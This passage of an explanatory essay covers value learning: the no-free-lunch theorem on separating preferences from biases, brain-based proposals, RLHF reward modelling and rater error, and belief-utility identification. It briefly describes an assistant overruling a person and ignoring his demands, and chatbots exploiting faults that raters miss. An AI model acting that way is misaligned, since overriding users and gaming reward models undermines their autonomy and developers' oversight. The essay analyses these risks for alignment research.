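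Armstrong and Mindermann call such a shortfall "regret" and take a general bound on it from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any behaviour could produce under any reward function. The fraction is a half because, as in the party example, the shortfalls under R and −R always add up to the difference between the best and worst results, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference. A person's policy rules out no reward function, so the system cannot rule out the one under which it does this badly.

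This is a worst case, and the bound doesn't show how likely it is. If an assistant knew that 99 in 100 people who behave like Ben want to quit, it could give him no cigarettes and do well on average. But it could know this only if someone had already separated what those other people want from the mistakes they make.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity is a standard way to make this exact. It measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who chose the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy would find the right ones.

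They first prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible. Suppose the shortest program that outputs a planner and reward function fitting Ben's policy is a million bits long. We can add a few instructions that run this program and apply the planner to the reward function to get Ben's policy. The instructions then output a reward of zero and an indifferent planner that always produces that policy. If they take 200 bits, the program for the explanation in which Ben wants nothing needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar instructions give the explanations in which he wants everything he does or wants the opposite.

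They also prove that simplicity barely distinguishes an explanation from its mirror image. A program for p and R becomes a program for −p and −R with the addition of two minus signs, and reversing everything again restores the original, so neither program can be much longer than the other. (The parallel puzzle about feelings is whether two people could behave alike although what is pleasant for one is unpleasant for the other.)

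Both proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true explanation of Ben and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the results to languages that can express the extra steps in at most c additional bits, where c is small. Ordinary languages should qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop. But how small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

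The remaining step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable, in which Ben wants certain things and makes certain mistakes, is considerably longer than the shortest one. If so, an observer who strictly preferred simplicity would reject it. One of their reasons is that biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect in every situation. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for separating wants from errors and have not found one.

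These reasons are weaker than the proofs. They suggest that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but the argument requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for Ben's policy, which is also very complicated. If his brain produces behaviour by combining wants with faulty planning, the shortest program might work in the same way, and the reasonable explanation would then be among the simplest. The long search for a rule is also limited evidence, because nobody searching had a complete policy to work from.

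In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong restates the case without mentioning programs. He argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so some of that information must come from elsewhere. He is right that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences and biases, but this does not establish the conjecture, because a short program can contain information that its output lacks, such as the order of its steps.

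The mirror-image problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the simplest explanation of Ben's behavior is that he wants to quit but gives in to cravings. The opposite explanation, that he wants to smoke but gives in to guilt, is then only a few bits longer, and it might be shorter in another reasonable language. Such a small, language-dependent difference is a poor basis for deciding whether to give him a cigarette.

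This reasoning does not undermine physics, even though any physical theory also has a rival with two extra minus signs that cancel out. Both versions predict the same events, so an engineer would build the same bridge with either. An AI system designed only to predict Ben could ignore the problem for the same reason. But a system with a preference target separates R from p and acts on R alone, so the minus signs no longer cancel.

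Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count a program's running time, and find that the indifferent explanation still does well. The other two degenerate explanations also do well if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would favour a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity would favour a planner that always takes the best option.

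### Looking inside the brain

The theorems are about behaviour, but we could also look inside Ben's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which looking inside helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat it. He probably doesn't have it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

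For this one decision, the two reward functions are exact opposites. But suppose Alice follows a program we can read. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We can apparently infer what she wants from the program, though not from her move.

It does so only if the variable that appears to represent her chance of winning really does, and the variables in a brain are not labelled. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong shows how easily we could label them wrongly. Suppose we expect one part of the brain to hold beliefs and another to hold preferences, with both connected to a part that selects actions. We could label two thin bundles of nerve fibres "beliefs" and "preferences" and call everything else the action selector. The connections would be as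 we expected, and we would have arrived again at the explanation on which Ben wants nothing. This labelling is also simpler than a sensible one, because it does not have to specify where the boundaries between the parts are.

We can rule out such labellings by adding constraints on what counts as a preference, a belief or a bias. Armstrong suggests requiring that preferences change more slowly than beliefs when new information comes in, and adding facts about people, such as that red faces and shouting are signs of anger. In his optimistic scenario, a few of these constraints are enough for an algorithm to work out how to label the rest of the brain. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

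One commenter on the post asks whether preferences have to be part of the mechanism, since onlookers might instead calculate them from many parts together. Another replies that thinking in terms of preferences makes people easier to predict. For example, anyone who knows what hockey teams are trying to do can easily describe what happens when they switch ends for the second period. This is a good reason to expect that an AI system would develop something like preferences by itself. But the most useful way to predict Ben might involve two systems, one that drives him to smoke and another that drives him to stay healthy, and an assistant would still have to decide which one represents what Ben wants.

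Armstrong's own proposal starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons that people make in their heads. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of someone deciding whether to run or walk. The person considers a few things, such as their future health, how tired they are and how they will look to others, and holds the rest of the world fixed. Or they may consider only one thing, such as the monster behind them. The next stage, as summarised in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, sorts these comparisons into levels, because some preferences are about other preferences, and then combines them from the top level down into a single utility function over entire histories of the world.

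The proposal avoids the theorems because a comparison in someone's head is a fact about their brain as well as their behavior. But it also requires decisions that facts about the brain do not determine. In *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, Armstrong explains that he had to revise his definition because the first version could not capture a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". No brain scan could have exposed this fault, which was that the definition left out something he already regarded as a preference. Nor would a scan determine how much weight to give Ana's evening comparison against her morning one.

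### June Ku's proposal

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a more complete plan for reading preferences from the brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* presents the plan as code for an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The code is meant to solve the philosophical problems first, so that only engineering problems remain.

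The machine first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, a system of beliefs, preferences and rules for moving between them. It needs a way to translate brain states into states of the algorithm. Translating a brain state and then running the algorithm must always give the same result as letting the brain run for a moment and then translating. Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku adds further criteria in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm compresses the brain's causal workings well, has coherent beliefs, pursues its aims effectively and explains as much as possible.

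In Ben's case, the requirement that people pursue their aims effectively, which Ku calls charity, rules out the explanation that he wants the opposite of everything he does. It does not rule out the explanation that he wants exactly what he does, because he would then never make a mistake. Information about his brain should help rule that out, which is a real advantage over observing behaviour alone. If part of his brain represents lung cancer and steers him away from it, an algorithm without that part fits his brain badly, however well it fits his behaviour.

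But Ku's criteria can conflict. One algorithm may represent Ben as more rational while another describes his brain more compactly, so someone has to decide how to weigh rationality against compactness. Ben's evening cigarette is a lapse under one weighting but may be something he wants under another.

Ku would not accept that this makes preferences a matter of interpretation. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku defends functionalism, on which a physical state is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role, and is then as real as any other state. If charity is part of what "preference" means, a designer who interprets people charitably is only using the word correctly. A critic in the same discussion imagines a being that can predict every particle in a human brain, and so doesn't need the concepts of belief and desire. When Ku argues that these concepts give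 a better explanation, the critic asks, "better explanation for whom?" The critic would want such a being to interpret people by their own standards.

The critic also gives a small example of a reversed sign. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Someone who examined only the thermostat could not tell whether it was for heating or cooling a room, because that depends on whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner. Ku's machine has a model of the world outside the brain, so it could trace such connections. The example still shows that even a perfect brain scan may not be enough to determine what someone wants.

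At a later stage, the machine works out what people would value if they decided better by their own standards, and it is supposed to ignore changes in their values that come from noise or bias. A questioner objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a change is a distortion unless it comes from meeting the person's own higher standards for deciding what to value. The rule is clear, but it gives those standards authority over everything else Ben wants, and someone defending his evening cigarette could reject it.

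### How far human agreement helps

People separate wants from mistakes every day, without unlimited computing power. When a speaker freezes on stage, nearly everyone in the audience concludes that the speaker is afraid, not that the speaker wanted to stand there in silence. The theorems apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation. An AI system would need these same normative assumptions.

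If almost everyone shares these assumptions, they may be easy to supply. A single instruction that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the explanation that Ben always does the reverse of what he wants. Armstrong suggests that pointing an AI system to a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the research as roughly true might be enough, if the system understands human concepts. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, the answer was that it would not, but that it would come closer than other approaches and might be refined. Current language models can explain anchoring and why a smoker might pay to have cigarettes locked away, so the condition about understanding human concepts is much easier to meet than when Armstrong wrote this in 2021.

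Researchers already add assumptions of this kind by hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. Similar assumptions matter when someone helping to train a chatbot picks the worse of two answers by mistake.

But human agreement has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of them to support their conjecture. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The values people report can also depend on the order of the questions. An AI system that relied on common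 judgement would therefore need a way to choose whose judgement to use and how to ask for it.

Agreement about a case may also depend on what people think is good for the person. Most people would say that Ben wants to quit and that the cigarettes are his weakness. Suppose a young man from a strict religious family pays a friend to lock away his novels, but reads any novel someone lends him. His behaviour has the same pattern as Ben's, but many people would say he wants to read and that guilt is the mistake. The difference seems to come from their opinions of cigarettes and novels. His family, who know him better, might say the opposite.

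It matters who is right, because an AI system that attributes mistakes to people has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person plans imperfectly, a system that maximises the person's reward function can get more reward by controlling what the person does, though they note that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. An assistant that assumes all of Ben's behaviour shows what he wants will keep giving him cigarettes, while one that is sure he wants to quit may lock the drawer without being asked and ignore him when he demands the key.

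## Learning from the comparisons used to train AI

Chatbot developers usually ask people narrow questions instead of trying to infer what a person wants from everything that person does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a request and two answers that a language model wrote, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores each answer, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

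### From choices to scores

Raters don't supply scores, so developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Under Bradley-Terry, if A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the chance is 95%. Developers use the rule in reverse, so if 73% of raters chose A, they infer that A leads by 1. The difference between the two scores equals the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of picking A and the chance of picking B. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

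This formula is an assumption about the raters' planners, namely that raters make random mistakes, and make them equally often in any two pairs with the same difference in score. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that developers need some assumption of this kind, so the important question is how well this one describes raters.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds two things that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out:

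log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better a fully informed rater would find A than B by the standard the developers want raters to apply. Attention is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default is whatever draws raters to A regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen. The motivation for the equation is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ration their attention because processing information takes effort, so the harder a difference is to check, the less it affects the choice.

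Suppose raters compare two soup recipes that differ in quality by just 0.1, and their attention is 1. They also compare two answers about combining medicines, one of which has a dangerous dose in the middle of a fluent paragraph. The true difference between these answers is 4, but attention is 0.025. With no default, the log odds are 0.1 in both cases, so 52.5% of raters pick the better option. Xing describes the first choice as hard because the options are close and the second as hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish between them, so it scores the dangerous answer almost as high as the safe one. If raters had given the medical answers full attention, 98% would have picked the safe one.

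Collecting more votes would measure the 52.5% more precisely but wouldn't show which kind of choice produced it. Votes also become less informative as attention falls. When attention is already low, cutting it to a tenth means about a hundred times as many votes are needed to find out which answer is better, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of attention.

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

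| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

If ε is 0.1, A wins 52.5% of the votes against B and against C, and B wins 62% against C. The majority is right in all three comparisons, but no set of scores can reproduce these votes, because differences in score have to add up. If A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, then A should lead C by 6ε, but its lead in the votes is only ε.

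Training therefore settles on a compromise. Let C's score be 0, A's x and B's y. If raters see each pair equally often and the log odds are small, the best-fitting scores are approximately those that minimise

(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most raters preferred it to B. B scores higher because its advantage over C was easy to see, while A's advantages were hard to see. The calculation uses the exact voting probabilities, so more votes would not correct the ranking. Xing finds the same reversal without the approximation when ε is 0.4.

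Equal attention to every pair would prevent this, since the fitted scores would be the true values multiplied by a constant. Defaults can also distort the scores in ways that are harder to detect. If raters give every confident-sounding answer the same bonus, the differences between scores still add up and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the scores combine merit with the bonus. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the scores reflect what raters would think after careful study.

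No method can recover the true values from the votes alone. To prove this, Xing takes any values for the three answers, even ones that make C the best, and any levels of attention. He then sets the default for each pair to the observed log odds minus attention times the difference in value. The result matches the observed votes exactly. Ruling out defaults would fix the order of A, B and C in this example, but not the distances between them. Values of 100, 1 and 0 would fit the votes as well as 2, 1 and 0 if raters gave very little attention to A's advantages.

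Even with perfect knowledge of attention, identifying the "true" difference would still require a normative assumption, because that difference depends on the standard developers want raters to apply. Someone has to decide, for example, how much weight to give accuracy relative to warmth.

### What split votes can mean

Xing tested whether a single set of scores could account for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the log odds, measured as a share of their sum of squares. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, chance alone produced an average of 2.5%, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2%.

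This is good evidence that no single scale fits these votes, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. Xing acknowledges that pooling visitors with different tastes, or different kinds of requests, can produce the same pattern. The excess was largest for coding questions, where checking an answer takes effort, but that result could easily be due to chance. There was no excess for mathematics, where checking can also take effort. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result.

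Differences in taste are also hard to see in the votes on a single pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split among anonymous raters who have to pick one of two answers. Every rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or none may have a preference and all pick at random because the form requires a choice. The votes fit all three explanations equally well, but the explanations call for different responses. Developers might average out wavering, but firm disagreement is a reason to give different users different answers.

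It would help to ask the same people twice and to let them abstain. When asked again, people with firm preferences repeat their choice, while the others contradict themselves half the time. Abstentions show how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two changes together are enough to separate the explanations, assuming that only a stable taste links a rater's two answers. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. Another change is to ask raters about AI responses one at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average value of a response and how much that value varies, but that adding two questions about whether a response meets a given standard makes it possible to determine both.

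None of these questions reliably exposes a hidden difference. A rater who overlooks the dangerous dose may call both medical answers good enough, and may abstain because they look equally good, as someone comparing the soup recipes might.

### When someone misses half their successes

People's choices also depend on what they have learned from experience, and they may have learned it wrongly. Suppose Carla has two exercises for back pain. One helps on 80% of the days she tries it and the other on 40%. She notices the improvement only half the time, and never imagines one that didn't happen. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give a formula for how well each exercise seems to her to work. If μ is the true success rate, u the chance that she registers a success as a success, and v the chance that she mistakes a failure for one, the apparent rate is

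uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.5 and v = 0, Carla's exercises seem to work 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices then follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose exercises really do work 40% and 20% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. No amount of watching their choices can therefore distinguish them. In simulations with several other values of u and v, algorithms trying to identify the biased user from choices alone did no better than chance. If an assistant knows of a treatment that works 60% of the time, it should suggest it to the unbiased person but not to Carla, who already has an exercise that works more often.

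Biechy and colleagues consider an observer, such as the assistant, that can make whatever the user chooses fail several times in a row. This does not expose Carla's bias, because she registers failures correctly and so loses confidence at the same rate as the unbiased person. In the same model, a run of guaranteed successes should expose it, because she would miss about half of them, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only failures.

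Confirmation bias makes people who expect success tend to see failures as successes. Forced failures can expose it, because an unbiased person soon gives up on an option that keeps failing, while a strongly biased person carries on. In simulations, an observer could tell the two apart about 95% of the time after 16 rounds if it dictated which option they tried, and after 27 if they chose freely. According to the paper, even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive for real users, and systems should never fabricate outcomes. The paper leaves open whether watching alone could reveal this bias.

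This result is compatible with the theorem that even complete knowledge of behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes, because Biechy and colleagues assume much of what the theorem leaves open. Both users in their model want successes, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and use the same method to choose, so they differ only in how they register outcomes. Without those assumptions, someone who keeps doing a failing exercise may simply enjoy it. The experiment distinguishes between two planners when the observer already knows what the person wants.

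### Response times and gaze

Researchers can record more about how people choose, such as their response times, instead of interfering. In economics, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) note in *Time will tell* that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without an assumption about how the noise is distributed. They show that a condition on response times can replace this assumption.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to raters, using the drift diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. A rater gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one answer reaches a boundary, b. The evidence builds up at an average speed v, which represents how strongly the rater prefers that answer. The chance of choosing it is σ(2bv), so only the product of b and v can be inferred from choices. A cautious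 rater with a weak preference (b = 2, v = 0.25) and a hasty one with a strong preference (b = 0.5, v = 1) both choose it 73% of the time. But in the model the cautious rater takes 16 times as long on average, so response times can be used to tell them apart.

To estimate the average preference of anonymous raters, Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If caution varies, a slow answer may reflect a careful rater rather than a weak preference. They tested the method on 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, estimates that used response times scored 0.998, while Bradley-Terry estimates from choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. Both were scored against an average of Bradley-Terry estimates for each participant, so the test could not reveal an error shared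 by all those individual estimates.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption: faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same rater. It therefore compares response times only within these groups. On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% as much data. Recording response times also takes almost no effort, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out, but Echenique and colleagues say that the standard datasets for training language models do not yet include them.

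It is less clear that response times would reveal hidden differences. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the gap that the choices almost entirely lacked. But people could see both bars. A rater who doesn't notice a dangerous dose has no reason to hesitate over it, and one who is unsure about the dose may hesitate as long as someone choosing between similar recipes. Response time seems to measure the difference a rater perceives, and that perception is wrong when the real difference is hidden.

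Eye movements have similar limits. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, recorded the gaze of 30 people as they chose between pairs of AI-generated images. Even without the final glance, which was the best predictor, gaze predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. How often people looked back and forth between the images predicted with 66% accuracy whether they would report high confidence, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Developers could use this to give less weight to hesitant choices, but it would not help with confident mistakes.

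Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) added gaze data to a reward model in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*. On one dataset, spreading each predicted glance over neighbouring words, as human vision does, raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7%. Another model generated the gaze data from the text, so the system had no new information about what the actual raters had looked at. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters' choices, so a reward model that copied their oversights would score well.

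### Modelling unreliable raters

Some researchers try to model raters' mistakes directly. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate each rater's reliability together with the scores. Reliability multiplies the difference in scores and ranges from 1 for a good rater to −1 for someone who tends to pick the worse answer, with 0 for someone who clicks at random. This helps when careless or malicious raters disagree with everyone else, but not when nearly all raters make the same mistake, because the method would then treat the few who avoid it as unreliable.

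The model also has a small version of Ben's mirror-image problem. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices fit a crowd of honest raters and a crowd of saboteurs equally well. Developers can reasonably assume that most raters are honest, but they cannot learn this from the choices. Shejole and colleagues describe earlier models that allow for specific biases, such as a tendency to pick an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Designers of those models have to decide in advance which influences are irrelevant.

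Correcting mistakes that most raters share requires some standard outside their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model how likely it is that each choice reflects a known bias, and give suspect choices less weight. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people say that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before any training on these labels, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training that gave suspect choices less weight.

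Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but barely changed where the judge was close to guessing. The test questions also had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. The Linda problem has a logically correct answer, but there is no comparable proof that someone who prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one is biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it risks paternalism for a language model to override what people said they preferred, but they defend their method by saying they use it only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

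### Why reward models often work

An engineer could object that reward models work well in practice, because developers have used them to turn language models into assistants that people find useful. This would be surprising if choices revealed as little as these results suggest. Some of these studies support the objection. In the Chatbot Arena data, the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit, and Xing attributes more than half of this loss to sampling noise. Echenique and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry model was already close to their target without response times.

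This success is evidence that the model's assumptions are roughly true in ordinary cases. For them to hold, raters have to notice the differences that matter about equally well from one pair to the next. Any features that attract raters regardless of merit must have little effect on their choices, or be features that users want anyway. Raters' mistakes also have to differ enough from person to person to cancel out. These conditions are plausible when someone asks for a politer version of an email, because most readers can quickly see whether the new version is polite and still makes its point.

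It is much less plausible for a long computer program with a subtle security flaw, or a business plan whose costs appear years later. Xing expects such cases to become more important as AI systems improve, because people will find it harder to evaluate their work unaided. Training can also make the problem worse by pushing a chatbot towards whatever scores highly, including answers with faults that raters tend to miss. Xing cites earlier findings that reward models pick up superficial features such as length, and that they become less reliable as developers optimise a chatbot harder against them.

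As with the smart pantry, accurate predictions of people's choices would not reveal these failures. User satisfaction would not reveal them either, since a user who cannot spot the error may still be satisfied. Some fields have an independent check, such as running a program against a set of tests. But the program is then judged by the tests, and passing them is little evidence of how well the reward model captured anyone's preferences.

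A better test would vary how much raters can find out about the answers they compare. Xing calls for experiments on how more time, better access to information and help from AI affect people's choices. Researchers could plant errors of known severity in some answers, then give one group a minute to compare them and another group an hour and a reference book. If the second group mostly chose the safe medical answer, the even split in the first group would suggest that raters had missed a real difference, not that the answers were about equally good. That conclusion assumes that better-informed choices more accurately reflect what raters want. Few would dispute that here, because the raters in the first group presumably wanted safe advice too and only misjudged which answer gave it.

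## Separating what people want from what they believe

The raters who overlooked the dangerous dose chose badly because of a false belief. But choices depend on beliefs even when people are careful and plan without mistakes, so two rational people with different beliefs can behave alike while wanting different things.

### Two people with umbrellas

Dana and Emil are leaving for work. Dana thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and getting wet would be a loss of 10 for her. Emil thinks the chance is 40%, but getting wet would be a loss of only 5 for him. An umbrella is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to Dana and 0.4 × 5 = 2 to Emil. Carrying one is a loss of 1 for each of them, so they both take one.

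Now suppose an assistant packs Dana's and Emil's bags and knows the true chance of rain is 15%. An umbrella is then worth 1.5 to Dana and 0.75 to Emil. If the assistant should act on the true chance, it should pack Dana's umbrella and leave Emil's at home. To do this, it has to know how much each of them minds getting wet, and it can't learn that from seeing them both take umbrellas.

The problem is general. Let p(s) be the probability that a person gives to a state of the world s, such as rain, and let u(x, s) be the value to them of an outcome x in that state. In the standard theory, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of p(s) × u(x, s) over all states. Now take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none is zero, and define new values v = (p/q)u. Then

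Σ p(s)u(x, s) = Σ q(s)v(x, s)

because q cancels out. Someone with beliefs q and values v therefore ranks every action exactly as someone with beliefs p and values u does. As the economist Jacques Drèze puts the point, probabilities and values enter these calculations only as products, so choices do not identify them separately.

To match Dana in every choice, Emil has to value everything half as much as she does if it rains (0.2/0.4) and 1.33 times as much if it stays dry (0.8/0.6).

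| | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 20% | 40% |
| Loss from getting wet | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella in dry weather | 1 | 1.33 |
| Value of a euro in rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a euro in dry weather | 1 | 1.33 |

Emil's values are plausible. An umbrella is more of a nuisance on a dry day, and he may have less use for money when rain keeps him indoors. Given his beliefs, the average burden of carrying the umbrella is still 1, and at the true 15% chance of rain he is still better off without it.

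Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some early theorists did not consider this a real problem, because both descriptions of Emil predict the same choices. He replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their choices. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert plans to buy a house. The assistant, by contrast, has its own information about the weather and needs only Emil's values, but it cannot infer them without knowing what he believes.

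### Why new evidence does not help

If carrying an umbrella cost Emil 1 whatever the weather, some weather forecasts would lead him and Dana to act differently, because they start from different beliefs. Suppose a sunny forecast is 0.4 times as likely before rain as before dry weather. After seeing it, Dana puts the chance of rain at 9% and Emil at 21%. The umbrella is then worth 0.91 to her and 1.05 to him, so only Emil takes one.

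With the costs in the table, this difference disappears. After the forecast, Emil expects carrying the umbrella to cost him 1.16, because a dry day has become more likely, and he leaves it at home as Dana does. The same happens with any other forecast. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the probability of each state by L(s), which is how likely the evidence was in that state, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rescaling does not affect which action is best, and the multiplication preserves the identity:

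Σ p(s)L(s)u(x, s) = Σ q(s)L(s)v(x, s)

The argument assumes that Dana and Emil agree about how reliable the forecast is in each kind of weather. They will still disagree about how likely a sunny forecast was, which matters below.

### What bets reveal

The traditional way to measure beliefs is to offer people bets. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, we can describe the person as maximising expected value with a unique set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world. Without that assumption, any set of probabilities q fits the person's choices as well as p does. If a euro is worth the same to Emil in rain and in dry weather, the ratio p/q has to be the same in every state, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, p and q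 must be equal.

Suppose Dana and Emil are each offered a ticket that pays €10 if it rains. Dana thinks the chance of rain is 20%, so she will pay up to €2 (0.2 × 10). Emil thinks the chance is 40% but would get half as much out of the prize, so he will also pay up to €2 (0.4 × 5). An assistant that made Savage's assumption would conclude that Emil thinks the chance of rain is 20% and would lose 10 by getting wet, and it would then pack his umbrella.

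The assistant cannot detect this by checking whether a person's choices satisfy Savage's conditions. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) shows this with the example of a surgeon whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of survival, but he will enjoy everything half as much if she dies. His bets satisfy all of Savage's conditions, yet an observer would infer from them that he puts her chance of survival at two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, an observer would infer that he considers her death impossible. His wife might rely on that opinion when deciding whether to have the operation.

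A husband who would become more cautious about money after his wife's death is easier to detect, because he would bet inconsistently and the observer would notice that something was wrong. But Baccelli finds that, in general, only one conclusion about beliefs is safe even when all the conditions hold: a person who cares which prize they get in some event does not consider that event impossible.

In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the difficulty serious but said he was willing to "live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested describing outcomes more fully, for example as "€50 and my wife has died". But to measure beliefs his way, we would then have to ask people about impossible bets, such as one that pays "€50 and my wife has died" whether or not she survives.

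### Asking people directly

The simplest alternative is to ask Emil how likely he thinks rain is. If he says 40% and means it, we can tell him apart from Dana. Baccelli explains that economists prefer bets partly because they want the beliefs a person is ready to act on, which may differ from the ones the person reports. Emil might say 40% because a colleague did. Paying him for accuracy does not solve this problem, because the payment is itself a bet, and a euro is worth less to him when it rains.

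We can also ask people what they would want if they believed something else. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) propose conditions for deriving beliefs and values together from the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. In the umbrella example, the method would start with a question like "Would you take one if the chance of rain were 15%?" Dana would say yes and Emil would say no, which is enough for the assistant to pack their bags but not to identify their actual beliefs. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique result because it depends on an arbitrarily chosen probability, but a system first designed by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one.

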